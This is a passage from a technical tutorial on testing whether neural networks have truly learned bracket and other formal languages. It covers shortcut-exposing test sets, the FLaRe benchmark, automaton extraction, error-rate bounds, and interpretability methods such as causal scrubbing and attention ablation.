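Numerical precision is another possible cause, as with the LSTM counter that drifted on long strings of a's and b's. When precision is the cause, the size and direction of the errors are more informative than the number of failures. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026) plots the position where a model ends a string of a's and b's against the correct position. As the strings get longer, the model stops earlier relative to the correct position.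 Training on more data than the original experiment used did not remove the problem.

Repeating the four-group test at each length, starting with lengths from the training data, can separate a shortcut from these causes. A network that uses equal counts and the first symbol gets 0% on the third group even when the strings are short. A network that applies the prefix test imprecisely does well on short strings and gets worse as they get longer, probably starting with strings whose violations are brief and late. If it also begins to reject balanced strings, its counting or position information has probably failed, because a rule that checks only necessary conditions accepts every balanced string.

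A single average over many lengths hides how accuracy changes with length. In Molinolo De Ferrari's thesis, a transformer trained on strings of up to 96 symbols, with three bracket types, scored 75% on strings of 32 to 128 symbols. The thesis suggests that the network was correct up to length 96 and failed after that. With evenly spread lengths, this would give a score of about 67% if the network got every longer string wrong and 83% if it guessed on them. The reported score lies between the two, so only accuracy at each length could show whether the suggestion is right.

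### The FLaRe benchmark

Butoi and colleagues built a benchmark called FLaRe (Formal Language Recognition) to test networks directly on accepting and rejecting strings, because theories about classes of formal languages describe recognisers. Experiments where a network predicts symbols or produces an output string give evidence about a different kind of task, even if it looks similar.

FLaRe contains 18 languages. Seven are regular, meaning a finite automaton can recognise them. These include parity and strings of two bracket types nested up to three deep. The other eleven need more memory than a finite automaton has. They include strings with more ones than zeros, strings followed by their reversal, and correct binary additions.

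For each language, the benchmark needs only a program that draws valid strings of a chosen length and one that tests membership. For a regular language, the first program chooses a possible length at random, then takes a random path of that length through the automaton.

Half the negative examples begin as random strings. The other half begin as valid strings, which the program changes with one or more random insertions, deletions or replacements. It makes one edit half the time, two a quarter of the time, and so on. It then runs the membership test and tries again if the result is still in the language.

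This method works for many languages, but it doesn't target particular shortcuts. In FLaRe's bracket language too, a single edit leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of some type, so a network that only counted each type separately would reject at least half of the edited strings without checking how the brackets nest.

Butoi and colleagues trained networks with about 64,000 parameters on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on 5,010 strings of up to 500 symbols, about ten per length. The first figure in each table cell is the mean accuracy over ten runs with the best of four training objectives. The second is the highest accuracy among 40 networks from a separate set of runs, in which the researchers used strings of up to 80 symbols to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep.

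| Language | Transformer | Simple RNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and last symbols match | 99% / 100% | 60% / 100% | 83% / 100% |
| Parity | 56% / 60% | 71% / 100% | 90% / 100% |
| Two bracket types, up to three deep | 70% / 82% | 95% / 100% | 91% / 98% |
| More ones than zeros | 97% / 100% | 90% / 95% | 95% / 100% |
| String, marker, reversed string | 64% / 87% | 70% / 95% | 74% / 95% |
| Binary addition | 64% / 88% | 74% / 92% | 74% / 92% |

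Recurrent networks did better than transformers on most of the 18 languages. No architecture reached 100% on any language except the regular ones and the majority language in the fourth row.

Some of the scores just above 90% may come from a shortcut. On binary addition, the recurrent networks made mistakes only on strings that had the form of an addition but gave the wrong sum. A network that checked only the form would make the same mistakes. None of the three architectures scored above 93% on a task where a string lists moves around a ring of five positions and then gives the final position. They did poorly on strings that had the right form but the wrong final digit, and larger networks, more data and more of these strings didn't help.

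Butoi and colleagues also grouped negative strings by edit distance, the smallest number of edits needed to turn a string into a member of the language. On the bracket language and one other, the transformer had the most trouble with strings one or two edits away, even though the training data contained many such strings.

Edit distance is a useful measure of how closely a negative example resembles a valid string, but not necessarily of how well it exposes a shortcut. With one bracket type, invalid strings that pass the equal-count test are always at least two edits from any valid string.

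### What completion and next-symbol scores can hide

In a completion task, a network fills in a missing bracket. In *Can the Transformer Learn Nested Recursion with Symbol Masking?*, Bernardy, Ek and Maraev (2021) trained transformers on strings of 20 brackets with five bracket types. They tested the networks by hiding a closing bracket and everything after it, then having the network predict the bracket's type, which random guessing would get right 20% of the time.

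In the training strings, matching brackets were at most 9 positions apart. On strings where they could be up to 19 apart, the best design averaged 84.4% accuracy over ten runs, but its accuracy varied with distance. It was high for adjacent brackets, fell below 50% at distance 13, and was high again at the longest distances. The average alone is therefore weak evidence that the network could match brackets over long distances.

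A network using a stack would have no reason to do better at distance 19 than at 13. The researchers attribute the difference to counting. When matching brackets are at opposite ends of the string, the test hides very few symbols, so a separate counter for each bracket type is enough, as in the last-bracket task described earlier. At intermediate distances, several types may still have open brackets, and the counts don't show which type must close next. A recognition test with crossed pairs such as `([)]` would expose this method.

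Averaging next-symbol prediction scores over positions can hide a shortcut. A closing bracket is illegal when the running total is zero, which happens before an average of 2.5 of the 20 symbols in a random balanced string of length 20. A network that always predicts that both brackets are legal is therefore right at 87.5% of positions without counting. It gets no complete string right, because it is always wrong about the first symbol.

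Altabaa and colleagues nevertheless prefer next-symbol prediction for brackets. They argue that it is hard to design negative examples that rule out every shortcut, and that a network which predicts every set of legal next symbols has also decided whether the string belongs to the language. The second argument holds if the network is right at every position, including in its predictions of where the string may end. The researchers therefore gave credit only when a network got the whole sequence right.

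In this format, though, the network doesn't have to remember a violation until the end of the string. Using the network as a recogniser still requires testing it on unbalanced strings.

### Testing several seeds

As the bracket experiments showed, the seed can determine which rule a network learns, so group scores from one run may not hold for the next. If one run in five learns a shortcut, there is a 33% chance that none of five runs will learn it, and an 11% chance that none of ten will.

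You should also report the group scores for each network separately. In FLaRe, the LSTMs had a mean accuracy of 90% on parity, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Eight networks at 100% and two at 50%, which is no better than guessing, would give those figures, but so could other combinations.

How to combine results across seeds depends on the question. Altabaa and colleagues count a task as solved if at least one network passes, which is reasonable for testing whether an architecture can learn it. Judging a single network requires its own scores, and judging a training procedure requires the share of seeds that pass in every group.

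## Searching for strings the network gets wrong

Test groups like those in the previous section catch shortcuts that somebody has thought of. If nobody has guessed the shortcut, you can search for mistakes, either by testing every short string or by using the network's behaviour to choose which strings to try.

### Running every short string

There are $2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{20} = 2{,}097{,}150$ non-empty bracket strings of up to 20 symbols, few enough to run a small network on all of them. Comparing its outputs with the exact test gives a complete list of its mistakes at those lengths.

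The list of mistakes can also reveal the rule the network uses. A network that checked only for equal counts, an opening bracket at the start and a closing one at the end would make 42,484 mistakes, about 2% of the total. The shortest is `())(()`, and six more have length 8. Looking at the shortest mistakes first helps because they have the fewest features that could explain them.

Exhaustive checking up to a given length doesn't show whether a network handles longer strings correctly. A network that checks the final total but applies the prefix test only to the first 20 symbols gets all 2,097,150 nonempty strings of up to 20 symbols right, yet it accepts the unbalanced 22-symbol string made of ten copies of `()` followed by `)(`.

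With an alphabet of two brackets, each extra symbol of length doubles the number of strings to test. There are about 2.2 trillion bracket strings of up to 40 symbols, and testing them all at 100,000 strings per second would take more than eight months. The number grows faster with larger alphabets. With 38 symbols, there are three billion strings of length 6 alone.

### Extracting an automaton

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav describe a search that builds a finite automaton to imitate a recurrent network and, in the process, finds strings the network may misclassify. The search uses L\*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987 for learning an unknown automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton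 is right and, if it is wrong, must return a counterexample, which is a string the automaton misclassifies. In this search, an automaton is right if it agrees with the trained network, even where the network departs from the language it was supposed to learn.

L\* treats two strings as leading to the same state until it finds a continuation that distinguishes them. For example, a network that handles short bracket strings correctly accepts the empty string and rejects both `(` and `)`, so L\* begins by giving the two brackets the same state. The network accepts `()`, so the automaton accepts both `()` and `))`. The network rejects `))`, which makes it a counterexample. L\* then also records whether the network accepts each string when it is followed by `)`.

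| String so far | Does the network accept it? | Does it accept the string plus `)`? |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no |
| `(` | no | yes |
| `)` | no | no |
| `((` | no | no |

The table has three different patterns of answers, so the new automaton has three states. It is correct for brackets nested one deep, but it gives `((` the same state as `)`, treating both as strings that can never become balanced. The counterexample `(())` corrects this and leads to an automaton for depth two.

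Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network, but equivalence queries are hard because nobody can compare an automaton with a network on infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues therefore compare the automaton with an abstraction, a rough finite version of the network. They divide the space of the network's internal states into regions and treat each region as one state.

1. Start with a single region that covers the whole space.
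2. Follow the proposed automaton and the abstraction side by side, trying short strings before long ones. Note which automaton state goes with which region.
3. If the network and the automaton classify a string differently, return that string as a counterexample. L\* uses it to build a better automaton.
4. If one region goes with two automaton states, take a string that led to each state. Add to both strings a continuation that the automaton accepts after one and rejects after the other, and run the extended strings through the network.
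5. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either extended string, return that string as a counterexample. Otherwise the region contains network states that behave differently, so split it and go back to step 2.
6. Stop when the automaton and the abstraction agree, or when time runs out.

Because the initial partition is so coarse, the search could stop too early on a trivial automaton. To prevent this, the user supplies one string the network accepts and one it rejects, and the first split creates many regions at once.

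A counterexample shows only that the network and the proposed automaton differ. The network classified `(())` correctly, but the automaton was incomplete. Finding the network's mistakes requires running the exact membership test on every counterexample.

### Networks with perfect scores that failed the search

The search found mistakes in three networks that had scored 100% on at least 20,000 training strings and on 2,000 test strings. The times below are for the search that returned the string shown. Earlier searches in the same run took a few seconds more.

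| Network | Language | String it wrongly accepted | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Simple e-mail addresses | `25.net` | 1.6 s |
| GRU | Lists in the JSON data format, without nesting | `[[,]` | 7.1 s |
| LSTM | Letters mixed with the digits 1 to 5, in order | `aca11` | 85.4 s |

The address has no `@`, and `aca11` lacks the digits 2 to 5. In the digit task, L\* proposed the correct automaton after 9.5 seconds, so a search with a one-minute limit would have returned that automaton without revealing the network's errors.

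The search of the digit network returned 13 strings, including `aca11`, made of a few letters followed by `11`. The network accepted five of them, such as `elrs11`, and rejected eight, such as `hu11`. All 13 are outside the language, and the letters should make no difference. An automaton with seven states can recognize the language, but the extracted automaton had 118 states after 400 seconds. These results prove that the network had not learned the language, but they don't point to a simple rule that it followed instead.

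The JSON network's mistakes were a little more regular. Seven of the eight counterexamples it wrongly accepted did not end with a closing bracket. But it correctly rejected other unfinished lists, such as `[T,S,`, so "ignores the ending" does not fully describe its behaviour either.

Weiss and colleagues also searched for errors in a GRU trained to recognise balanced brackets with letters scattered among them. The GRU had labelled all 44,697 training strings correctly. The first counterexamples were balanced strings of increasing depth, each exposing a fault in the automaton. The ninth, found after about 42 seconds of searching in total, was an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

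### When random sampling is enough

Weiss and colleagues also tried random sampling as an alternative to the guided search, with up to 1,000 strings of each length and a 400-second limit. It found no counterexamples for the e-mail network. Only about one in two million six-symbol strings ends in `.net`, so a sample of 1,000 would almost never include a string like `25.net`. For the bracket GRU, random sampling found two counterexamples and the guided search found ten. The resulting automaton was correct only to depth 2, compared with depth 8 for the guided search.

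Sampling does much better when mistakes are common. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs on 30 randomly generated automata with five-letter alphabets. They wrote 138 specifications, each an automaton that accepts every string the network is allowed to accept. In their guided method, an exact algorithm compares each automaton that L\* proposes with the specification. Any string that the proposed automaton accepts and the specification rejects is a suspected mistake, which they check by running the network on it.

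| Method | Cases where it found a mistake | Average time | Average length of the string found | Average number of strings run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Search guided by the specification | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |
| Extract an automaton, then check it | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |

Random sampling succeeded most often here, but the networks only had to exceed 95% accuracy on their training data, so many of them probably made frequent mistakes. The e-mail network had a perfect score, and its mistakes were far too rare for random sampling to find.

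The guided search is still better for understanding a mistake, because its strings are short and come with an automaton. One mistake was `abcee`, and the automaton returned to the same state after reading `abce`. The researchers repeated that part from 1 to 100 times, and the network wrongly accepted every resulting string. They found such repeating patterns for 81 of the 109 mistakes. You can do the same by hand with brackets, for example by putting more and more copies of `()` in front of `())(()`. If the network accepts all of these strings, you have found a class of failures.

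### Languages that no finite automaton recognises

L\* is guaranteed to finish only if some finite automaton matches the network exactly. No finite automaton matches a network that handles brackets perfectly, so L\* would keep proposing automata that go to depth 3, 4, 5 and so on without end. In the experiment with letters and brackets, the automaton reached depth 8 in 400 seconds, while the training strings went as deep as 11, so a network that failed only at depth 12 would have passed.

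A loose specification partly avoids the problem. For brackets, you could use an automaton that follows the running total exactly from 0 to 10 and accepts any string whose total goes above 10 before it goes below 0. Every string that this automaton rejects is unbalanced, so the network is wrong if it accepts one. The automaton misses mistakes on strings that go above 10 first, because it accepts all of them.

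The search order also limits what these methods find. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) identifies breadth-first exploration of a finite set of states as the major limitation of the algorithms it reviews. If a mistake appears only on long strings, such a search finds it late, if at all. When a network has learned something complicated, the automaton can grow to tens of thousands of states before the time limit.

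### Extraction from transformers

A transformer has no state that it updates from symbol to symbol, so it is less clear what to divide into regions. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the activations at the latest position, just before the output layer. They also replace the accept/reject automaton with a Moore machine, which can give each state any kind of label, such as the set of symbols that may legally come next.

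The method was tested on one-layer transformers trained on strings of 32 symbols. For bracket strings nested one or two deep, it recovered the correct machine in all six runs, each time in 0.3 seconds or less.

In two of their three parity runs, the search stopped within a quarter of a second and returned the correct two-state automaton, even though the transformers had not learned parity. On strings of 100 symbols, the transformers were right only 46% of the time over the last ten positions, and their first mistake came after about 17 symbols on average. The search had presumably compared only short strings, on which the transformers were right. It is therefore worth testing an extracted automaton against the network on long strings before relying on it.

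Extraction can also expose a fault that scoring misses. Adriaensen and Maene describe a machine that ignores illegal closing brackets. It can still get a perfect whole-string score in next-symbol prediction, because nothing after the first illegal symbol counts. But the machine is in its accepting state after reading `())`, so it would accept that string if it were used as a recogniser and judged only by its final state.

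Black-box methods don't need the network's internal states. *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues) uses the automaton built so far to choose further test strings. *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig) applies a testing method of this kind to RNNs and transformers. That method won a contest in extracting simpler models from trained networks, described in *TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023).

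A program can count without limit, so it may suit bracket languages better than a finite automaton. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite a trained transformer as a program in a language whose operations mirror the transformer's. They then delete every part that has little effect on its predictions. For strings nested up to four deep, this leaves a four-line program that computes the shares of opening and closing brackets so far and allows the string to end when the two are equal.

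Based on that program, one string to try is `))((`. It has equal shares of opening and closing brackets, so the program would allow it to end there, as the equal-count test would. This is not a fault in next-symbol prediction, which is the network's task, but it would be a fault if someone used the last output to recognise balanced strings.

Extraction worked for 9 of the 14 formal-language models that stayed accurate on longer strings, and for none of the three that did not. The method may therefore produce no program for the networks that rely on shortcuts. Huang and colleagues also count a program as faithful if it matches the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs, so the two can still differ on the rare strings you are looking for.

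### Using the network's internals to choose strings

Knowing what one component does can be enough to predict where the network will fail, so you can guide a search without a complete program.

A hobbyist's experiment with toy transformers shows how to use a network's weights to look for strings it may get wrong. The models had one or two layers and were trained to predict each next letter in 24-letter sequences, made by repeating a random block of six letters four times. The weights showed that the direct path from input to output, which bypasses attention, lowered the probability of whatever letter the model had just read. This usually helps, because a random letter matches the one before it only once in 26 times. But it should hurt the model on blocks with doubled letters, such as `AABBCC`.

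Such blocks make up about one in 17,576 of those in the training distribution, so an ordinary test set would contain hardly any. On sequences built from them, the one-layer model's average loss rose from 1.24 to 2.31, meaning that the typical probability it gave to the correct letter fell from about 29% to 10%. The two-layer model's loss rose from 1.40 to 2.31. Part of each increase must come from the first block, where no model could have known that a letter would repeat, so the figures overstate how badly the models copied the later blocks.

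The weights also suggested that, given a sequence with two different blocks, such as `XYZRSTABCDEF`, the two-layer model would go back and copy `XYZRST`, while the one-layer model would repeat `ABCDEF`. Tests on many such sequences confirmed this, although the models had similar losses on ordinary data.

In the two-layer construction for brackets described earlier, late, brief violations produce the weakest signal, so strings containing them are good candidates to test. An explanation can guide the search in this way before it is proven, because running the strings shows whether the network fails on them. Showing that the component causes the failure requires the interventions covered in the next section.

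### What finding no mistakes proves

Suppose a network gives wrong answers on a share $p$ of the strings in some distribution. The chance that $N$ independent random strings reveal no mistake is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If the network makes no mistakes on $N$ strings, you can say with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below about $3/N$. If the rate were higher, you would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a mistake. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same rule to surgeons who report no complications in a sample of more than 30 patients.

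The next table shows how the rule works when the network fails on one string in a million.

| Random strings tested | Chance of seeing no mistake | Upper limit on the error rate if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 3,000 per million |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 300 per million |
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 30 per million |
| 1,000,000 | 36.8% | 3 per million |
| 3,000,000 | 5.0% | 1 per million |

A network that gets one string in a million wrong will almost certainly make no mistakes on a test of 10,000 strings. If it then processes a million strings a day from the same distribution, there is a 63% chance that it makes at least one mistake on the first day. If somebody can choose the strings, the low error rate offers no protection, because they need only one string that the network gets wrong and can send it as often as they like.

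If a bracket network's only mistake on strings of length 20 were to reject ten opening brackets followed by ten closing ones, its error rate on uniform random strings of that length would be one in 1,048,576. Testing every string once would find the mistake, but testing the same number of random strings would miss it 37% of the time, because some strings would be drawn repeatedly and others not at all.

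The limit applies only to the distribution you sampled. If half the test strings were balanced, the string the network gets wrong would come up once in 33,592 draws on average, and about 100,000 draws would give a 95% chance of finding it. The same network's error rate would be about 31 times higher.

The strings must also be fresh, because they are no longer an independent sample if you retrain the network after each mistake and test it on them again. Strings from a guided search don't count towards $N$ either, since they weren't drawn at random. When an automaton search ends without finding a mistake, there is no comparable formula for the error rate.

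The rule also shows how large each test group should be. If the network gets every string right in a group of only 37, its error rate on such strings could still be as high as 8%. With 1,000 strings, the limit falls to 0.3%.

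## Examining how the network reaches its answer

Test strings show which answers a network gives, and examining its internal computation can help explain why. If you know which parts of the network check the number of brackets and which check their order, you can predict how it will treat untested strings. But an explanation of the network, like the rule the network learned, can fit ordinary data and still be wrong.

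### A classifier with separate checks

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets. It had three layers with two attention heads each, and no mask, so every position could use information from the whole string. It gave its answer at a marker placed before the first bracket. The training data mixed random strings with adversarial ones. The network classified 99.99% of random strings correctly. It did poorly on the adversarial strings, so the team tried to explain only its success on random ones.

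The network appeared to check strings from right to left. For each position, a first-layer head computed the share of opening brackets from there to the end. In a string with equal counts, this share is above one half exactly when the part before that position has more closing than opening brackets. In `())(()`, for example, the last three symbols, `(()`, are two-thirds opening brackets, and the first three, `())`, have one more closing bracket than opening. For such strings, checking that the share never exceeds one half therefore gives the same result as the prefix test.

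The team assigned jobs to three later heads:

- The "count heads", one in the second layer and one in the third, check that the whole string has equal counts and begins with an opening bracket.
- The "order head", also in the third layer, checks that the share never exceeds one half.

The first-bracket check is redundant because the order check covers it. On their own, the count heads would implement the rule that fits dinner pool's description and accept `())(()`. This network seemed to contain both that shortcut and a check on bracket order.

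The team also found that opening and closing brackets move the first-layer head's output in almost exactly opposite directions, so the head represents a share of $p$ as a signal proportional to $2p - 1$. The hand-built two-layer construction described earlier uses the same quantity.

The team's measurements of each third-layer head's contribution to the answer only partly matched this explanation. The count head should have accepted strings that fail only the order check, but it pushed about half of them towards "unbalanced". The team had some evidence that the other second-layer head detected some of these strings and passed the information on.

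### Testing the explanation by swapping activations

The team then tested its explanation with causal scrubbing, a method that swaps activations between strings. Activations are the numbers that the parts of a network produce as it runs. If a head checks only for equal counts, its output on `(())` should be interchangeable with its output on any other string with equal counts. The method has six steps:

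1. Write down which parts of the network matter and which feature of the string each one computes.
2. Choose a reference string at random. Its correct label is the answer that the altered network should give.
3. For each part that matters, choose a random string that agrees with the reference on that part's feature.
4. For the parts that supposedly don't matter, choose a string with no restrictions.
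5. Run the network on the chosen strings, take each part's activations from its own string, and combine them into one answer.
6. Repeat this for many reference strings and average the loss.

The loss on a string is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label, so a confident mistake adds a lot to the average. The team converted the average loss to a percentage called "loss recovered", where 100% is the unaltered network's loss of 0.0003 and 0% is the loss of 4.30 that results from shuffling its answers among the strings.

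In the first version of the explanation, the count heads check only for equal counts. This version recovered 88% of the loss. When the reference string is `(())`, it allows a count head's activation to be replaced with the one from `))((`, which also has equal counts but makes the head signal "unbalanced". Swaps like this can make the altered network reject balanced strings. The altered network's average loss was 1.31 on balanced strings and 0.25 on unbalanced ones.

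Adding the first-bracket check to the explanation ruled out these swaps. The loss on balanced strings halved to 0.65, and the loss recovered rose to 93%.

The team then claimed, more specifically, that the count heads get all the information they use about the counts from the first-layer head's output at the first bracket, in the form $2p - 1$. It also claimed that the order head depends only on whether the share at each position exceeds one half.

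The claim about the order head recovered only 77% at first. The first-layer head gave some weight to brackets before each position as well as those after it. Adjusting the share to account for this raised the figure to 84%.

The adjusted share still gives an exact test. In a string with equal counts, opening brackets make up half of the whole, so if the part after a position has too many, the part before it has too few. The head gives the later part more weight than its length alone would give it, so the weighted average exceeds one half exactly when the later part has too many opening brackets.

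The full explanation combined the detailed claims about both kinds of check. It recovered 72%.

### A loss worse than a constant answer's

The full explanation's 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the strings in the dataset were balanced. A model that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of

$$-0.26\ln 0.26 - 0.74\ln 0.74 \approx 0.57.$$

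On the team's scale, this constant answer recovers 87%. The table compares it with the team's results, with losses calculated from the percentages where necessary.

| Explanation or baseline | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered network | 0.0003 | 100% |
| Count heads also check the first bracket | 0.30 | 93% |
| Count heads check only the counts | 0.52 | 88% |
| Detailed claims about the count heads | 0.56 | 87% |
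| Constant answer | 0.57 | 87% |
| Detailed claims about the order head | 0.69 | 84% |
| Full explanation | 1.22 | 72% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% |

The team acknowledged this problem in a later comment and said it probably should have included the constant answer in its results. It still considered the explanation meaningful because the altered network's predictions were very confident, so its mistakes raised the loss a great deal. The team expected rescaling the network's outputs to bring the loss well below the constant answer's. A critic replied that, without very extensive justification, other people had no reason to care about scores worse than the constant answer's.

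A model's confidence can greatly affect its loss, even when its answers stay the same. In the test of the detailed claims about the count heads, the altered network was right on 87% of strings, whereas always answering "unbalanced" would be right on 74%. A model with 87% accuracy has a loss of 0.61 if it gives every answer a probability of 99%, but 0.39 if it gives every answer a probability of 87%.

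The team's reply is therefore plausible, but the team did not report a rescaled loss for the full explanation. The 72% figure is weak evidence until someone calculates that loss.

### How correlated features hide a wrong explanation

The first version of the explanation was wrong about the count heads, but its 88% result did not clearly show this. The team noticed that if it had run only that experiment, it would not have known to improve the explanation.

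The wrong feature was hard to detect because it usually has the same value as the right one. At length 20, checking the first bracket as well as the counts changes the result for only 8.8% of uniformly random strings, so the two versions of the explanation allow nearly the same swaps for most reference strings.

You can tell the two versions apart with swaps on which they disagree. Suppose the reference is `(())` and you replace a count head's activation with one from `))((`. If the answer changes, the head responds to something besides the counts, which could be the first bracket or the order of the brackets. A second swap, from `())(()`, helps to tell which, because this string also has equal counts but begins with an opening bracket. A head that responds only to those two features should behave as it does on `(())`.

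The choice of data can also hide mistakes about the order head. Few strings in the random dataset pass the count heads' check but fail the order check, and these are the strings where the order head should determine the answer. An average score over random strings gives them little weight, so they need to be scored separately, as in a behavioural test.

A vague explanation can also score well. The claim that the network's output depends on whether the string is balanced recovers 100% of the loss, but explains nothing about how the network works. Judging an explanation therefore requires considering how specific it is as well as how much loss it recovers.

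Adding detail to an explanation can even raise its score for the wrong reason. The team split the order head's input at each position into several parts and took each part from a different string. This raised the loss recovered from 77% to 84%, apparently because mixing the strings diluted stray signals of imbalance. The team did not consider the higher figure legitimate and suggested letting an adversary choose among the swaps that an explanation allows, so that the explanation would be tested against the most damaging ones.

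### Attention patterns that predict the rule

An internal pattern can help predict a network's behaviour even if nobody knows what the pattern does. Li and colleagues tested this on the 270 transformers described earlier, using each network's attention on ordinary strings to predict how it would treat strings with equal counts in an invalid order.

They looked at the attention from the end marker, where these networks give their answer, to each bracket. A violation is a position where the running total is below zero. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold separates its attention to violations from its attention to all other positions. The researchers looked for heads that tracked violations on at least 80% of the ordinary strings containing both kinds of position.

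Nearly all the heads found were of two types. A violation-detecting head always favours violations. A sign-matching head favours positions of the same kind as the last one, so it favours violations if the string ends below zero and other positions if it doesn't.

| String | Running total | Positions a violation-detecting head favours | Positions a sign-matching head favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
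| `)(((` | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 |

Among networks with a violation-tracking head, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type, and 8% had both. No first-layer head in any network tracked violations, so one-layer networks had no such heads. This fits the two-layer construction, in which the violation signal exists only after the first attention step.

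Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, the presence of either type of head was a good predictor that a network would reject more than half of the strings in the out-of-distribution test set. The prediction had a precision of 0.96, meaning that 96% of the networks with such a head did so. Its recall was 0.68, so about a third of the networks that rejected more than half the strings had no such head.

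Rejecting more than half is a low standard for correct nesting, because a rule that checks only the counts and the first and last symbols would also meet it. So finding one of these heads is a reason to expect the network to do better on badly ordered strings, but not evidence that it has learned the language.

The presence of a head also scored 0.73 for networks with unfamiliar settings on the ranking measure described earlier, where guessing gives 0.5.

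A statistical model scored 0.75 using five general features of attention, such as the share on the last tenth of the string. None of these features refers to the prefix test, so the predictions did not require knowing how a network checks nesting.

### What happened when the researchers flattened attention

To test whether the networks relied on these attention patterns, Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly over the positions available to it. This ablation stops heads from attending more to violations than to other positions but leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

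Accuracy on the out-of-distribution test strings fell in networks with violation-detecting heads and rose in networks with sign-matching heads. Both types of head were associated with better nesting, but the sign-matching pattern seemed to interfere with it. The researchers saw the same contrast when they flattened one head at a time and when they replaced each attention pattern with its average over the test set.

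The table above suggests a possible reason. Every out-of-distribution test string ends with a total of zero, so a sign-matching head shifts attention away from violations. Flattening the attention restores some of it to the violations. In the two-layer construction, a uniform average at this stage is enough to detect a violation.

The contrast appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the out-of-distribution test strings. When they used behaviour on ordinary strings instead, flattening tended to lower test accuracy for both types. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings consistently favoured violations on the test strings. The researchers could therefore use ordinary data to predict that a network would probably do better on nesting, but not to predict what a particular head would contribute.

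Flattening lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on average. Across networks, this change correlated only weakly with the change in accuracy on the out-of-distribution strings ($\rho = 0.24$). The researchers suggest that networks contain backup circuits that work on in-distribution strings but become unreliable on others.

The small drop may have a simpler explanation, which is that ordinary strings never required the nesting check. The equal-count test is enough for every ordinary string in this experiment, and even attention can carry it out. An ablation can show what a part contributes only if the test strings need that contribution.

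In an experiment on English, the same researchers trained 79 transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two grammatical rules. A certain attention head again helped to predict which rule a network would follow on new sentences. This time, disabling the head changed almost nothing, so a head can be useful for prediction without supporting or obstructing the rule.

### Different attention patterns, same answers

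*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains why attention patterns alone can be a poor guide to how a network reaches its answer. The paper studies next-symbol prediction on sequences with several bracket types and limited nesting depth. Its main theorem covers two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only the type and depth of each bracket.

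Before a head averages information, it gives each position a score, and higher scores lead to more attention. Let $s(q, x)$ be the score that a closing bracket $q$ gives to an earlier bracket $x$. The theorem concerns matching pairs, an opening bracket $x$ and its closing partner $\bar{x}$. It requires

$$s(q, x) - s(q, \bar{x}) = s(q', x) - s(q', \bar{x})$$

for any two closing brackets $q$ and $q'$ that leave at least one bracket open. The gap between the two scores must be the same whichever closing bracket is doing the scoring.

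This condition lets completed pairs cancel out, because they don't affect which bracket must close next. Suppose the second layer attends evenly, so all the gaps are zero. Let each opening bracket contribute a vector that represents its type and depth, and let its partner contribute the opposite vector. In `([]`, the two square brackets cancel and only the round bracket's vector remains. The network can then predict that a round closing bracket is legal, even though it attends no more to the unclosed bracket than to the others.

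Wen and colleagues also prove that the condition is necessary for perfect prediction at every length, provided that every bracket contributes something to the output. If a completed pair did not cancel out, you could insert enough copies of it into a string that their combined contribution would overwhelm the information about which bracket is still open.

Many attention patterns meet the condition. The network can give the right answers whether a second head focuses sharply on the most recent open bracket, as one would expect from a network that imitates a stack, or spreads its attention evenly. The researchers trained networks with even attention, which reached over 99% accuracy.

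Ordinary training also produced varied attention patterns. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on strings with two bracket types, nested up to four deep. All the models were at least 97% accurate at predicting a closing bracket on in-distribution strings. They compared attention patterns across 40 random initialisations by summing the squared differences. The average difference was 2.20 with position encoding and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns.

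A clear attention pattern can also be irrelevant to the task. In one experiment, a one-layer transformer learned to copy its input with over 90% accuracy. Its attention focused on closing brackets, which doesn't help it copy the other symbols. A transformer can copy a symbol without attention because each layer also passes information straight through at the same position.

Wen and colleagues extend the argument to weights. They prove that two transformers can compute different functions even if a chosen weight matrix is identical in both. Their results mean that no general method can identify a network's algorithm from a single attention pattern or weight matrix. They don't rule out explaining a particular network by studying how its parts work together, or using attention to make statistical predictions, as Li and colleagues do.

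### Simplified networks that fail on new strings

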